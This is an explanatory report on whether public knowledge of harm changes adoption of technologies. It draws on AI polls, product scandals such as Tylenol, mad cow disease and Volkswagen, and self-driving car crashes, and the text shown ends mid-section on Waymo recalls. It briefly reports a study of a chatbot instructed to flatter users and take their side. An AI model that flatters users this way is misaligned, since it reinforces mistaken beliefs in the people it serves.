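# Does public knowledge of AI-caused harm change adoption, and would AI warning shots work?

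## What would it mean for known harm to change adoption?

More Americans are using artificial intelligence (AI), and more expect it to do harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, 51% said they had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% eleven months earlier. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Question wording can change such figures a good deal, but in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Roser compared five surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

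Many people who worry about AI must also use it. Only 27% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had never used AI tools, while 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Even if everyone who had never used AI was in that 55%, at least about 28% of adults had tried it and still expected more harm than good. The attitude-use gap is this difference between how people say they feel about a technology and how much they use it. It would not surprise a specialist in public opinion. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out that what people think about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that feelings do not translate directly into action.

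The gap matters to people who fear far more powerful AI, as well as to the sellers of chatbots. Many of them expect a smaller disaster to come first and frighten the public and governments into acting. They call this a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real, early enough for people to act on it. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry uses the term differently and counts only global catastrophes. People can also disagree about whether a given event was a warning shot, because that is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", as the writer Gwern put it in a remark relayed by a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

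The idea that a warning shot would work assumes that people who learn of a harm will then act differently. The history of older products and technologies offers a partial test of that assumption. If buyers, companies and lawmakers mostly carried on as before when earlier harms came out, there is less reason to count on them next time. The test is only partial because a government can restrict a technology that people are still happily using, so steady use after a scandal does not rule out a warning shot that works through law.

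### What can change

Adoption means how many people or organisations use a technology, how much they use it and what they use it for. It is a matter of behaviour, so polls about feelings do not measure it. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for medical advice but still uses it for spreadsheets has changed their adoption, although a count of users would not show the change.

Stated fear can rise while individual use stays the same. People can also switch from one brand to a rival while still using the same kind of product, which can ruin a company without reducing the technology's total number of users. A supply-side response is a change by a company, regulator or court that alters what users can get, such as a recall or a suspended permit. It may take away a product that users would have kept, so a fall in use after a recall is weak evidence that they were afraid. New law is the slowest of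 these outcomes and usually has the widest reach, because it binds companies that had no part in the original harm.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska led to changes in law and tanker design, but these didn't require drivers to burn less petrol. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023), a list of events that shaped the regulation of older technologies, says the spill resulted in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for oil tankers and banned some tankers from the bay where the spill happened. Drivers angry at Exxon could buy petrol from another company, which would reduce Exxon's sales but not oil consumption. Public concern about climate change rose soon after the spill, but AI Impacts judges that rise mostly unrelated to it.

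### Growth that hides a loss

Known harm changes adoption (or policy) if the result differs from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the harm not become known. Suppose a service has 100 million users and is growing by 5% a month when a scandal cuts its growth to 3%. Six months later it has a record 119 million users or so, but that is about 11% fewer than the 134 million or so it would have had without the scandal.

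| Months after the scandal | Users if growth stays at 5% | Users if growth falls to 3% | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 million | 100 million | none |
| 3 | 115.8 million | 109.3 million | 5.6% |
| 6 | 134.0 million | 119.4 million | 10.9% |
| 12 | 179.6 million | 142.6 million | 20.6% |

After *t* months the shortfall is 1 − (1.03/1.05)^*t*. If growth returns to 5% after the sixth month, the shortfall stops widening but does not close. The service stays 11% below its old path, even though its growth rate looks healthy. The damage seems smaller when measured in time, because without the slowdown the service would have reached 119 million users only a little over two months sooner.

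Known harm can slow adoption without making any existing user leave. Suppose a service grows 5% a month because new users add 8% and departures subtract 3%. If a scandal cuts new users to 6% and departures stay at 3%, growth falls to 3%. The whole effect comes from people who never signed up, so it doesn't show up in counts of cancelled accounts.

It is just as easy to blame a scandal for a slowdown that would have happened anyway. No service can grow by 5% a month forever, because it runs out of people to sign up. The figure of 134 million is correct only if growth would have held steady without the scandal, and in a real case nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

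Surveys are often too imprecise to show whether known harm has changed adoption. Epoch AI, a research group, ran three survey waves with the pollster Ipsos in March and April 2026 and estimated the share of American adults who had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the past week. The last estimate was 4.3%, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.4% to 5.4%. If a scandal left that share 11% lower than it would otherwise have been, the difference would be about half a percentage point, well inside the interval, and such a survey would probably miss it. Pollsters also reword their questions. For its October poll, Epoch AI changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and shortened the scale for days of use. *Polling on AI usage* (2026) cautions in its notes that such changes may affect how people report their use.

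### How researchers estimate what would have happened

One method is to compare the affected group with a similar group that the event did not reach. Change.org, a petition website, gave an AI tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australian users got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in the three early countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all the groups, provided the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers checked their answer with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of comparison groups, with the weights chosen to match the affected group's past.

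In the earlier example, the growing service's monthly growth fell from 5% to 3%. Suppose growth at a similar service with no scandal fell from 5% to 4.5% over the same months because of the summer holidays. The scandal would then account for only 1.5 points of the two-point drop, and the shortfall after six months would be about 8% rather than 11%.

A company's own rules sometimes create a comparison group. When Google put AI summaries above its search results, the summaries could cite ordinary communities on the discussion site Reddit but not those with adult content, although the normal search results listed both. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares the two groups before and after August 2024 and estimates the effect on commenting at about 12%. A scandal seldom leaves a group unexposed, because news of a death can reach users of every brand, in every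 country, on the same day.

Researchers then have to look for a break in the trend at the date of the event. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) does this with posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, around a change to the app. After the update, negative posts averaged about 141 a day and positive ones about 60, and the negative share stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. The researchers made the same comparison in other years to check that the shift wasn't seasonal. This is decent evidence that users were angry, but weaker evidence about whether they used the app less, since people can complain about an app and keep using it.

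Experiments create a comparison group by assigning people at random, so researchers don't have to find one. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people did a task with AI advice available, and researchers told some of them that a member of the research team would review how they used it. Pay depended only on performance. In rounds where the AI's advice differed from a person's first answer, the control group followed the advice 79% of the time, and people who expected a review followed it about 7 percentage points less often. The experiment concerns embarrassment rather than harm, but it recorded what people did.

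Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question of known harm in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner had small effects, lowering their moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their stated likelihood of returning to it by 0.15. It did not reliably reduce their belief that they were in the right, which the chatbot's flattery was reinforcing. The likelihood of returning was a questionnaire answer rather than observed behavior, and a banner over one short conversation is very different from months of headlines.

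Outside the laboratory, total use can change for several reasons at once. A company facing a scandal may release a better model in the same month, and the users who arrive for the model can hide the loss of those who leave over the scandal. If the company fixes the fault and use recovers, total use looks the same whether users never cared or cared a great deal and were satisfied by the repair. If the company withdraws the product during the repair, use falls to zero regardless of what users think.

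Using a rival brand as the comparison group can overstate or understate the effect of a scandal. If two million people leave the disgraced service for its rival, the service appears to lose four million users relative to the rival, even though nobody has given up this kind of product. Spillover, the damage that one firm's scandal does to the sales or reputation of other firms, causes the opposite error. If the scandal puts people off both brands, the rival shrinks too, and the comparison understates the effect.

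### Harm to whom, and from what

People have reason to respond differently when a product might hurt them than when it might hurt somebody else. Someone who fears bad medical advice from a chatbot can avoid it by not asking for any. But if they fear that AI will wipe out other people's jobs, quitting achieves almost nothing, because one customer makes so little difference. A law looks like the better remedy for that fear, so a person can consistently want strict regulation and keep using the product.

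Much of the worry about AI in American polls is about its effects on other people. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey, found a similar but narrower gap, with 40% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting one on themselves. To explain why their warnings had so little effect, Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on preventive health in which people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible to it. If the same holds for AI, much of the worry that pollsters record is unlikely to make anyone stop using it. Commenting on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from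 September, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Giving up AI would not protect them from other people's misuse of it.

The other distinction is between a defect in one product and a danger in a whole technology. If one company's chatbot has a fault, people can sensibly switch to a competitor, and a repair may be enough, but switching doesn't help if the danger lies in what all such systems can do. A warning shot has to convince people of this wider danger, yet the event may well be the failure of a single product. People have to infer the wider danger themselves, and they may infer it about the wrong technology. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, which had nothing to do with genetic engineering. AI Impacts nevertheless counts it among the events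 that contributed to a double-digit rise in opposition to genetically modified organisms in many European countries between 1996 and 1999.

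## Do buyers leave ordinary products after a scandal?

American shoppers bought less beef for about two weeks after a case of mad cow disease. In December 2003, US agencies announced that a cow in Washington State had the disease, whose human form is always fatal. Kuchler and Tegene (2007), in *U.S. Consumers Had Short-Term Response to First BSE Announcements*, tracked purchases by more than 7,000 households that scanned their groceries at home. They used data since 1998 to adjust for the long-run trend and the usual dips before holidays, and found that fresh beef purchases were unusually low for two weeks after the announcement, and frozen beef purchases for one. Frankfurter purchases fell too, including those of frankfurters without beef, so the disease was probably not the reason. The data were too noisy to show how many pounds of beef went unsold.

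Schlenker and Villas-Boas (2009), in *Consumer and Market Responses to Mad Cow Disease*, found that the discovery of the infected cow was followed by abnormal drops in supermarket beef sales and in the price of cattle futures, which are contracts to buy or sell cattle at a later date. Contracts with later dates fell less, which suggests that traders also expected demand to recover. Publicity had evidently moved the market even before there was an American case. After an Oprah Winfrey show about the disease, futures fell more than half as much as they later did when the infected cow was found.

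The scare didn't last. Kuchler and Tegene cite industry surveys in which awareness of the disease rose from 61% to 96%, while the share of people confident that American beef was safe also rose. They think this was because shoppers still believed their own chance of infection was tiny, as officials kept telling them. Beef demand fell for longer in Britain and Japan. Economists quoted in Washington State University's *Consumers key to ending meat crisis* blame distrust of government, and say the British public thought officials had lied.

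Airline passengers came back nearly as fast. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used reservations from travel agencies in five states to estimate how many people avoided the DC-10 after one crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 switched to another model of aircraft. Within two months, bookings were within 10% of the level expected without the crash, and the airlines had apparently not cut DC-10 fares to win people back. An earlier study of a DC-10 crash in Chicago, *After the Crash*, found no detectable resistance to the aircraft less than a year later.

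### Damage to firms that were not at fault

Some scandals also hurt the rivals that buyers might have switched to. American toy recalls rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007. About half of the 2007 recalls were for lead, and nearly all the recalled toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) tracked sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, concentrating on the Christmas season, when people buy about half of all toys. When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower, after allowing for the general fall in the market. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% fewer toys than at Christmas 2005.

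Parents had some reason to suspect the innocent firms, because most of them also made their toys in China. A recall did no extra harm to sales of a manufacturer's unrelated toys, perhaps because parents didn't know who made them. When a company called RC2 recalled its Thomas the Tank Engine trains, its Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5% relative to sales early in the year. Sales of other firms' Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%, about twice as much as sales of unrelated toys. By contrast, when Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, rivals' sales of other kinds of Dora toy rose by more than 40%. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the Thomas products were so alike that parents could not tell which ones were safe.

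Stores had to remove recalled toys, but 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 were already off sale, so removing them can't explain much of the fall. Other causes of the general decline are harder to rule out, and Freedman and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of it the recalls caused. They point out that book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by about 43%, so consumers were not cutting back on everything. Video games could have drawn money away from toys, although this is less likely for toys meant for babies. Household spending on the wider category of toys and games rose, so families may also have bought fewer but more expensive toys. The sales data end in December 2007, too early to show a recovery.

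The Volkswagen scandal had a similar effect on other German carmakers, whose only link to Volkswagen was their nationality. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) uses difference-in-differences and a model of what buyers are willing to pay to estimate the effect on the other German carmakers. It estimates that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on these firms' cars by $2,057 on average, and their annual sales by 34.6%. Both figures are relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the scandal, not to earlier sales. Buyers who no longer wanted a German car could buy a Japanese or American one, and these estimates don't imply that they drove less.

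### How much of Tylenol's recovery came from repair?

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, recalled 31 million bottles. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from 35% to 7% but was back to nearly 29% a year later, according to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983).

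The recall itself caused part of the fall. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol* that stores had removed 35% to 40% of the Tylenol line. If these products made up the same share of Tylenol's sales, and everyone who wanted them bought a rival brand, the removal alone would have cut Tylenol's market share to about 21% to 23%, accounting for 12 to 14 of the 28 points it lost. This is probably an overestimate, because some people switched to Tylenol tablets, so at least half of the loss came from people refusing Tylenol they could have bought. When the capsules came back, they would have restored the lost share only to the extent that people were willing to buy them again.

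Surveys taken during the crisis made Tylenol's recovery look unlikely. Moore reported that 87% of Tylenol users knew the maker was not responsible for the deaths, but 61% still said they were unlikely to buy the extra-strength capsules again, and half said the same even of the tablets. Joseph Chiesa, who ran the subsidiary that made Tylenol, complained that such research "reflects attitudes and not behavior", and the next year's sales were evidence for his view.

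The new triple-sealed packages began reaching stores after ten weeks, so buyers could see that the company had changed something. But Johnson & Johnson also ran television advertisements, gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, and had its sales staff make a million calls on doctors and pharmacists by the end of the year. Nobody can separate the effect of the seals from that of the promotions. The seals also can't have given the brand much of an advantage for long. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the government announced strict packaging rules for all such drugs five weeks after the deaths.

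The seals also did not end the danger. Another woman died from poisoned Tylenol in 1986, and Johnson & Johnson gave up capsules altogether. The victim's mother called that decision "three years too late", according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*. The packaging may well have reassured people in 1982, but a repair can reassure buyers without removing the danger.

Rival drug companies lost more stock market value over the packaging rules that followed the Tylenol poisonings than over the poisonings themselves. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain estimate in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Shares in 28 other pharmaceutical companies lost a total of about $8.68 billion around the packaging proceedings, but did not fall around the time of the deaths. Investors seem to have expected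 regulation to hurt the whole industry and customers' fear to hurt only Johnson & Johnson.

### The slow decline of smoking

Cigarettes are the main example of a product that lost most of its market after people learned it was deadly, but the loss took decades. A committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. More than twenty years later, about three in ten American adults still smoked. According to *The Impact of Addiction Information on Cigarette Consumption*, cigarettes smoked per person rose rapidly until about 1960 and then declined steadily for four decades.

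Cigarette sales had already dipped before the 1964 report, after health publicity in 1953 and 1954, but the effect had mostly worn off by the late 1950s, much as it later did with beef. The 1964 report led to a longer campaign. The Federal Trade Commission proposed warning labels 11 days after its release, and Congress required a milder label on packets in 1965. Antismoking messages on television followed, then a ban on broadcast advertising, higher state taxes and limits on where people could smoke. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco* says the limits on smoking in public grew out of frustration with how little education and persuasion had achieved.

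According to an article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, the price elasticity of demand for cigarettes is usually between −0.3 and −0.5, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 3% to 5%. If the elasticity stayed constant, doubling the price would cut consumption by only 19% to 29%. The article attributes most of the decline in smoking to growing concern about health. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes higher taxes, points out that after 1994 American smoking kept falling at the same pace whether taxes rose or stayed flat. But it also found a fairly strong link between taxes and consumption from 1980 to 1994.

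These estimates are open to dispute, partly because voters who have turned against smoking are more likely to support tobacco taxes, so some of the fall that follows a tax may be due to the change in opinion that produced it. The report also helped bring about the taxes and restrictions. An estimate of the news's direct effect should exclude their effects, but an estimate of its total effect should include them. The total effect is much larger, but it depended on lawmakers acting. The evidence shows that price alone did not cause the decline, but it can't clearly separate the effects of fear, advertising bans, smoking restrictions and changing manners.

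### Which conditions matter?

| Product | What buyers could use instead | Who was in danger | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beef in the US, 2003 | Other meat | The buyer's household | Purchases low for two weeks |
| DC-10 flights, 1989 | Other aircraft | The passenger | Over a third of bookings lost at first; within 10% of normal in two months |
| Recalled types of toy, 2007 | Other toys | The buyer's child | Sales about 30% lower at Christmas |
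| German cars other than Volkswagen, 2015 | Other makes | Mostly other people | Annual sales 34.6% lower |
| Tylenol, 1982 | Other painkillers | The buyer | Market share from 35% to 7%, then 29% within a year |
| Cigarettes, from 1964 | No safe cigarette | The smoker and people nearby | A decline lasting decades |

The largest sudden losses in these cases came where buyers could easily switch to a close substitute. Smokers couldn't, because changing brands didn't protect them and avoiding the harm meant giving up nicotine. But substitutes don't explain how long buyers stay away, since passengers returned to the DC-10 while other aircraft were still available.

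How much a product endangers its buyers does not reliably predict how many will stop buying it. Mad cow disease could kill people who ate beef, yet most people kept buying it. Cheating on emissions tests mainly harmed people who breathed the exhaust, but it reduced sales by a third even for German carmakers that hadn't cheated. Car buyers may have cared about the environment, or they may have taken the fraud as a sign that German firms would lie about other things too. Beef buyers seem to have responded more to how likely they thought the harm was than to how severe it would be.

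A repair probably helps people return, but the evidence is weaker than Tylenol's fame suggests. The DC-10 study recorded a rebound but did not establish whether a repair caused it. American officials tightened cattle slaughter rules within days of finding the infected cow, and demand for beef recovered quickly. But *After BSE Found, Consumers Still Demand Beef Cautiously* (Infection Control Today, 2006) reported that only about a quarter of the people in a Kansas State University survey said they had changed how much beef they ate, so there was not much demand to win back.

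Recalls of ground beef began to reduce purchases only after December 2003, according to a study of household purchases quoted in barfblog's *News amplification* (2016), a post on a food safety blog. Before then, recalls had no effect on purchases, even in the places they covered. The change lasted at least two years. This suggests that people's view of the risk had changed, but that the change showed only when there was more bad news. Kuchler and Tegene had taken the quick rebound in beef sales as a sign that people's view of the risk had not changed. An AI accident could likewise have no lasting effect on use and still make people respond more strongly to the next one.

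### Scandals that nobody studies

Researchers tend to study scandals that attracted attention, so the cases above probably exaggerate what usually happens when a harm becomes known. The toy study helps check this because it includes obscure recalls as well as famous ones. Freedman and colleagues counted the newspaper articles published in the month after each recall. When a recall had more than 100 articles, the manufacturer's sales of that type of toy were about 35% lower. They found no effect when there were fewer than ten. The recalls with the most coverage were all Mattel's, so something particular to that company could explain part of the difference.

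Studies of air crashes and poisonings support the same conclusion. Barnett and colleagues chose to study the Sioux City crash because it received intense publicity in a short time and because travel agency records could show the response. Freedman and colleagues cite a broader study of air crashes, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), that found little or no effect on demand. After 1982, people poisoned other brands of painkiller as well as Tylenol. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found significant stock market losses in only one of those later cases, the 1986 Tylenol poisoning, and the other brands had much less of a reputation to lose.

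A different kind of selection makes recovery look more common than it is. Business schools teach the Tylenol case because its sales recovered. A product that a company withdraws for good has no later sales to measure, so it is unlikely to appear in a study of how quickly customers return.

### What this means for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI products, such as chatbots, have close substitutes from other companies. The Tylenol and DC-10 cases suggest that a company whose chatbot caused a scandal could lose many customers quickly and later regain a good number of them. The whole industry is more likely to lose customers if people think the fault comes from something all the companies do, as seemed to be the case with lead paint from Chinese factories. Customers who left would then have to work without AI, which is a much bigger sacrifice than switching painkillers.

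People may not know which company to avoid. Moore reported that before the poisonings, fewer than 1% of consumers knew that Johnson & Johnson was Tylenol's parent company. Many businesses build another company's AI model into their own products, so a customer who wanted to avoid the model might not know which products used it. The toy recalls suggest that the model's developer could escape most of the blame, or that people could become suspicious of every product that looked similar.

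AI companies can also repair a product faster than Johnson & Johnson could, because they can change a chatbot for every user at once. But customers can't check the fix themselves, as they could check the seal on a bottle, so they have to trust the company. Regulators can remove physical AI products more easily than chatbots, and have ordered or prompted recalls of self-driving cars. A chatbot fix may come so soon that use hardly falls, whether or not the fix works.

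If the danger is in the technology as a whole, cigarettes are the closer comparison. Smoking declined a great deal with the help of taxes and restrictions, but the decline took several decades. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect, a decline that slow would come too late.

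## What happened to self-driving cars after people were hurt or killed?

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car from the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television show on her phone.

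Korosec reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) that Uber halted its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing there eight days after the death. Uber restarted on a smaller scale in Pittsburgh that December, and two years later it sold its whole self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora. The crash had set the unit back, but the unit was also very expensive, and Uber was looking for savings during the pandemic. The unit earned almost nothing from passengers, so a loss of frightened customers can't explain the sale.

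Investors kept backing Uber's rivals. Honda and SoftBank put a combined $5 billion into Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), in the year Herzberg died, according to Insurance Journal. That December, Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, opened a robotaxi service to hundreds of customers in the suburbs of Phoenix, the same metropolitan area where Herzberg died.

### Cruise and Tesla

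On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but stopped driverless rides nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and the company then cut about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than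 $10 billion on Cruise's robotaxis, stopped funding them, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. A California Assembly document lists Cruise as having lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator.

Tesla's customers, unlike Cruise's, could keep using the product after people died. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. In 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when neither he nor Autopilot braked for a truck crossing the highway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to give inattentive drivers stronger warnings. The recall was a software update, so owners kept their cars and Autopilot.

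Juries in California sided with Tesla in two trials in 2023. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot reached for his dropped phone and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, around 0.25% of its 2024 revenue.

Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016 and 1.8 million in 2023. Deliveries fell slightly in 2024 and again in 2025, to about 1.64 million, but by then the company faced more competition and widespread anger at the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The crashes may have reduced its sales throughout, since sales might have grown more without them. Car sales are also a poor measure of demand for Autopilot, because Tesla made the basic version standard in 2019, so even buyers who didn't want it got it.

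Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems or fully automated driving. These reports have made crashes harder to miss, but they don't include the miles driven, so they can't show which company's cars crash most often. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may never hear about a crash, which makes Tesla's count look worse by comparison. Proposals for reporting incidents with AI models have the same problem if nobody measures how much people use each model.

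### Did the crashes make people more afraid?

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked people since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said they would, as Gajanan reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017). The figure fell to 63% by December 2017, rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, and was still 71% in January 2019.

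A rise of ten points in four months is too large to be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people. It is good evidence that news of the crashes frightened people, although Uber's crash may not have been the only cause, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after Herzberg. But fear was higher in early 2017, before either death, than in April 2018 or January 2019.

A much smaller share of people said they were afraid in the later surveys (54% in 2021 and 55% in 2022), but AAA had by then moved from telephone interviews to a panel that mostly answers online. *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that its results are not directly comparable with those of earlier years, and *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* extends the warning to all data from before 2021. The share of people who were unsure was 7% in April 2018 and 28% in 2020, perhaps because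 it is easier to pick "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

As a rough correction, the table leaves out people who were unsure. Its figures come from Korosec, Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), AlbanyCEO's *AAA* (2021), AAA (2023), F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), InsideEVs and Kelley Blue Book.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust the car | Afraid, as a share of those with a view |
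| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 (telephone) | 78% | 19% | 80% |
| April 2018 (telephone) | 73% | 20% | 78% |
| 2021 (mostly online) | 54% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 (mostly online) | 55% | 15% | 79% |
| 2023 (mostly online) | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 (mostly online) | 66% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 (mostly online) | 61% | 13% | 82% |

With this correction, the apparent fall between 2018 and 2021 disappears. The correction is crude, since some people who now choose "unsure" might have told an interviewer they were afraid and others might not. But another survey, reported in AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018* (2022), also found only marginal changes in attitudes from 2018 to 2020, around the time AAA changed its method.

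The rise in 2023 is more likely to be real, because AAA used similar methods in 2022 and 2023. The Cruise crash can't have caused it, because AAA did the interviews in January, nine months before the woman was dragged. AAA's Greg Brannon said the rise wasn't entirely surprising after high-profile crashes in which drivers relied too much on existing technology, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle (2023). In AAA's 2024 survey, the first after the Cruise crash, the share who were afraid was two points lower than in 2023. The survey showed no national increase in fear after the crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi business, although it could have missed a change of a few points.

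The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) gives a more consistent series, because the survey kept the same definitions for all seven years. About 2,000 people took part each year, and the analysis covers licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about vehicle automation. Among these drivers, comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell, while comfort with automated trains rose. Trust in Level 2 systems, which include Autopilot, also rose.

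The Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxi crashes and risky driving may have shaped these views, but it didn't test this. The press also covered Autopilot crashes widely, yet trust in Level 2 systems grew. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, because most newer cars now have such systems. Control probably matters too. In AAA's 2020 survey, 72% said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong. Drivers who read about an Autopilot death can believe that they would have been paying attention and taken over in time, but robotaxi passengers can't take over.

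### Why robotaxis can fill up while most people are afraid

Waymo's rides grew from almost nothing while most Americans stayed afraid of self-driving cars. By August 2024, ten months after the Cruise crash, Waymo was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that in late 2025 it was providing more than a million a month, or about 230,000 a week, in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone. The American Bazaar (2026) put its paid rides at 500,000 a week by the end of March 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that in November the company still described the weekly total as more than half a million. The last two figures are too imprecise to show whether growth slowed over the summer.

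A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Pew found that 5% had ridden in a driverless car, while a larger survey by Batur and Pendyala at about the same time found that roughly 7% had.

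A small service needs only a small number of willing customers. Suppose 20 million adults live where Waymo operates, and that they feel the same way as the rest of the country. Then 23% of them, or 4.6 million people, would be at least somewhat comfortable riding. If each of them took one ride every two months, they would take about 530,000 rides a week, roughly what Waymo provides, even if the other 15 million adults never rode.

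The number of cars also limits the number of rides. If more people want rides than the cars can carry, a crash can scare off some customers without reducing the number of rides, and the remaining customers will wait less. Rides fall only when so many customers have left that cars stand idle. Ride counts are therefore a weak test of whether a crash frightened passengers when a company is short of cars. Waiting times and fares would be more sensitive to a loss of demand.

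Fear will matter more if Waymo tries to serve most of a city, because the company will have to persuade people who now say they would not ride. Some of them may change their minds after trying it. Bishop reports that among people who had already taken a driverless ride, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, while only 5% of other people did. But people who already felt comfortable were more likely to take a ride, so this difference overstates how much a ride reassures a nervous person.

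The people most at risk from self-driving cars may be those outside them. Herzberg was crossing a road, and the woman dragged by the Cruise taxi was also a pedestrian. In AAA's April 2018 survey, 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car. People outside the cars can't protect themselves by refusing to ride, but they can complain to a regulator, and in California the regulator can take the cars off the road.

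### California acts before anyone is hurt

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quotes a passenger who posted that their car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police during a ride in May.

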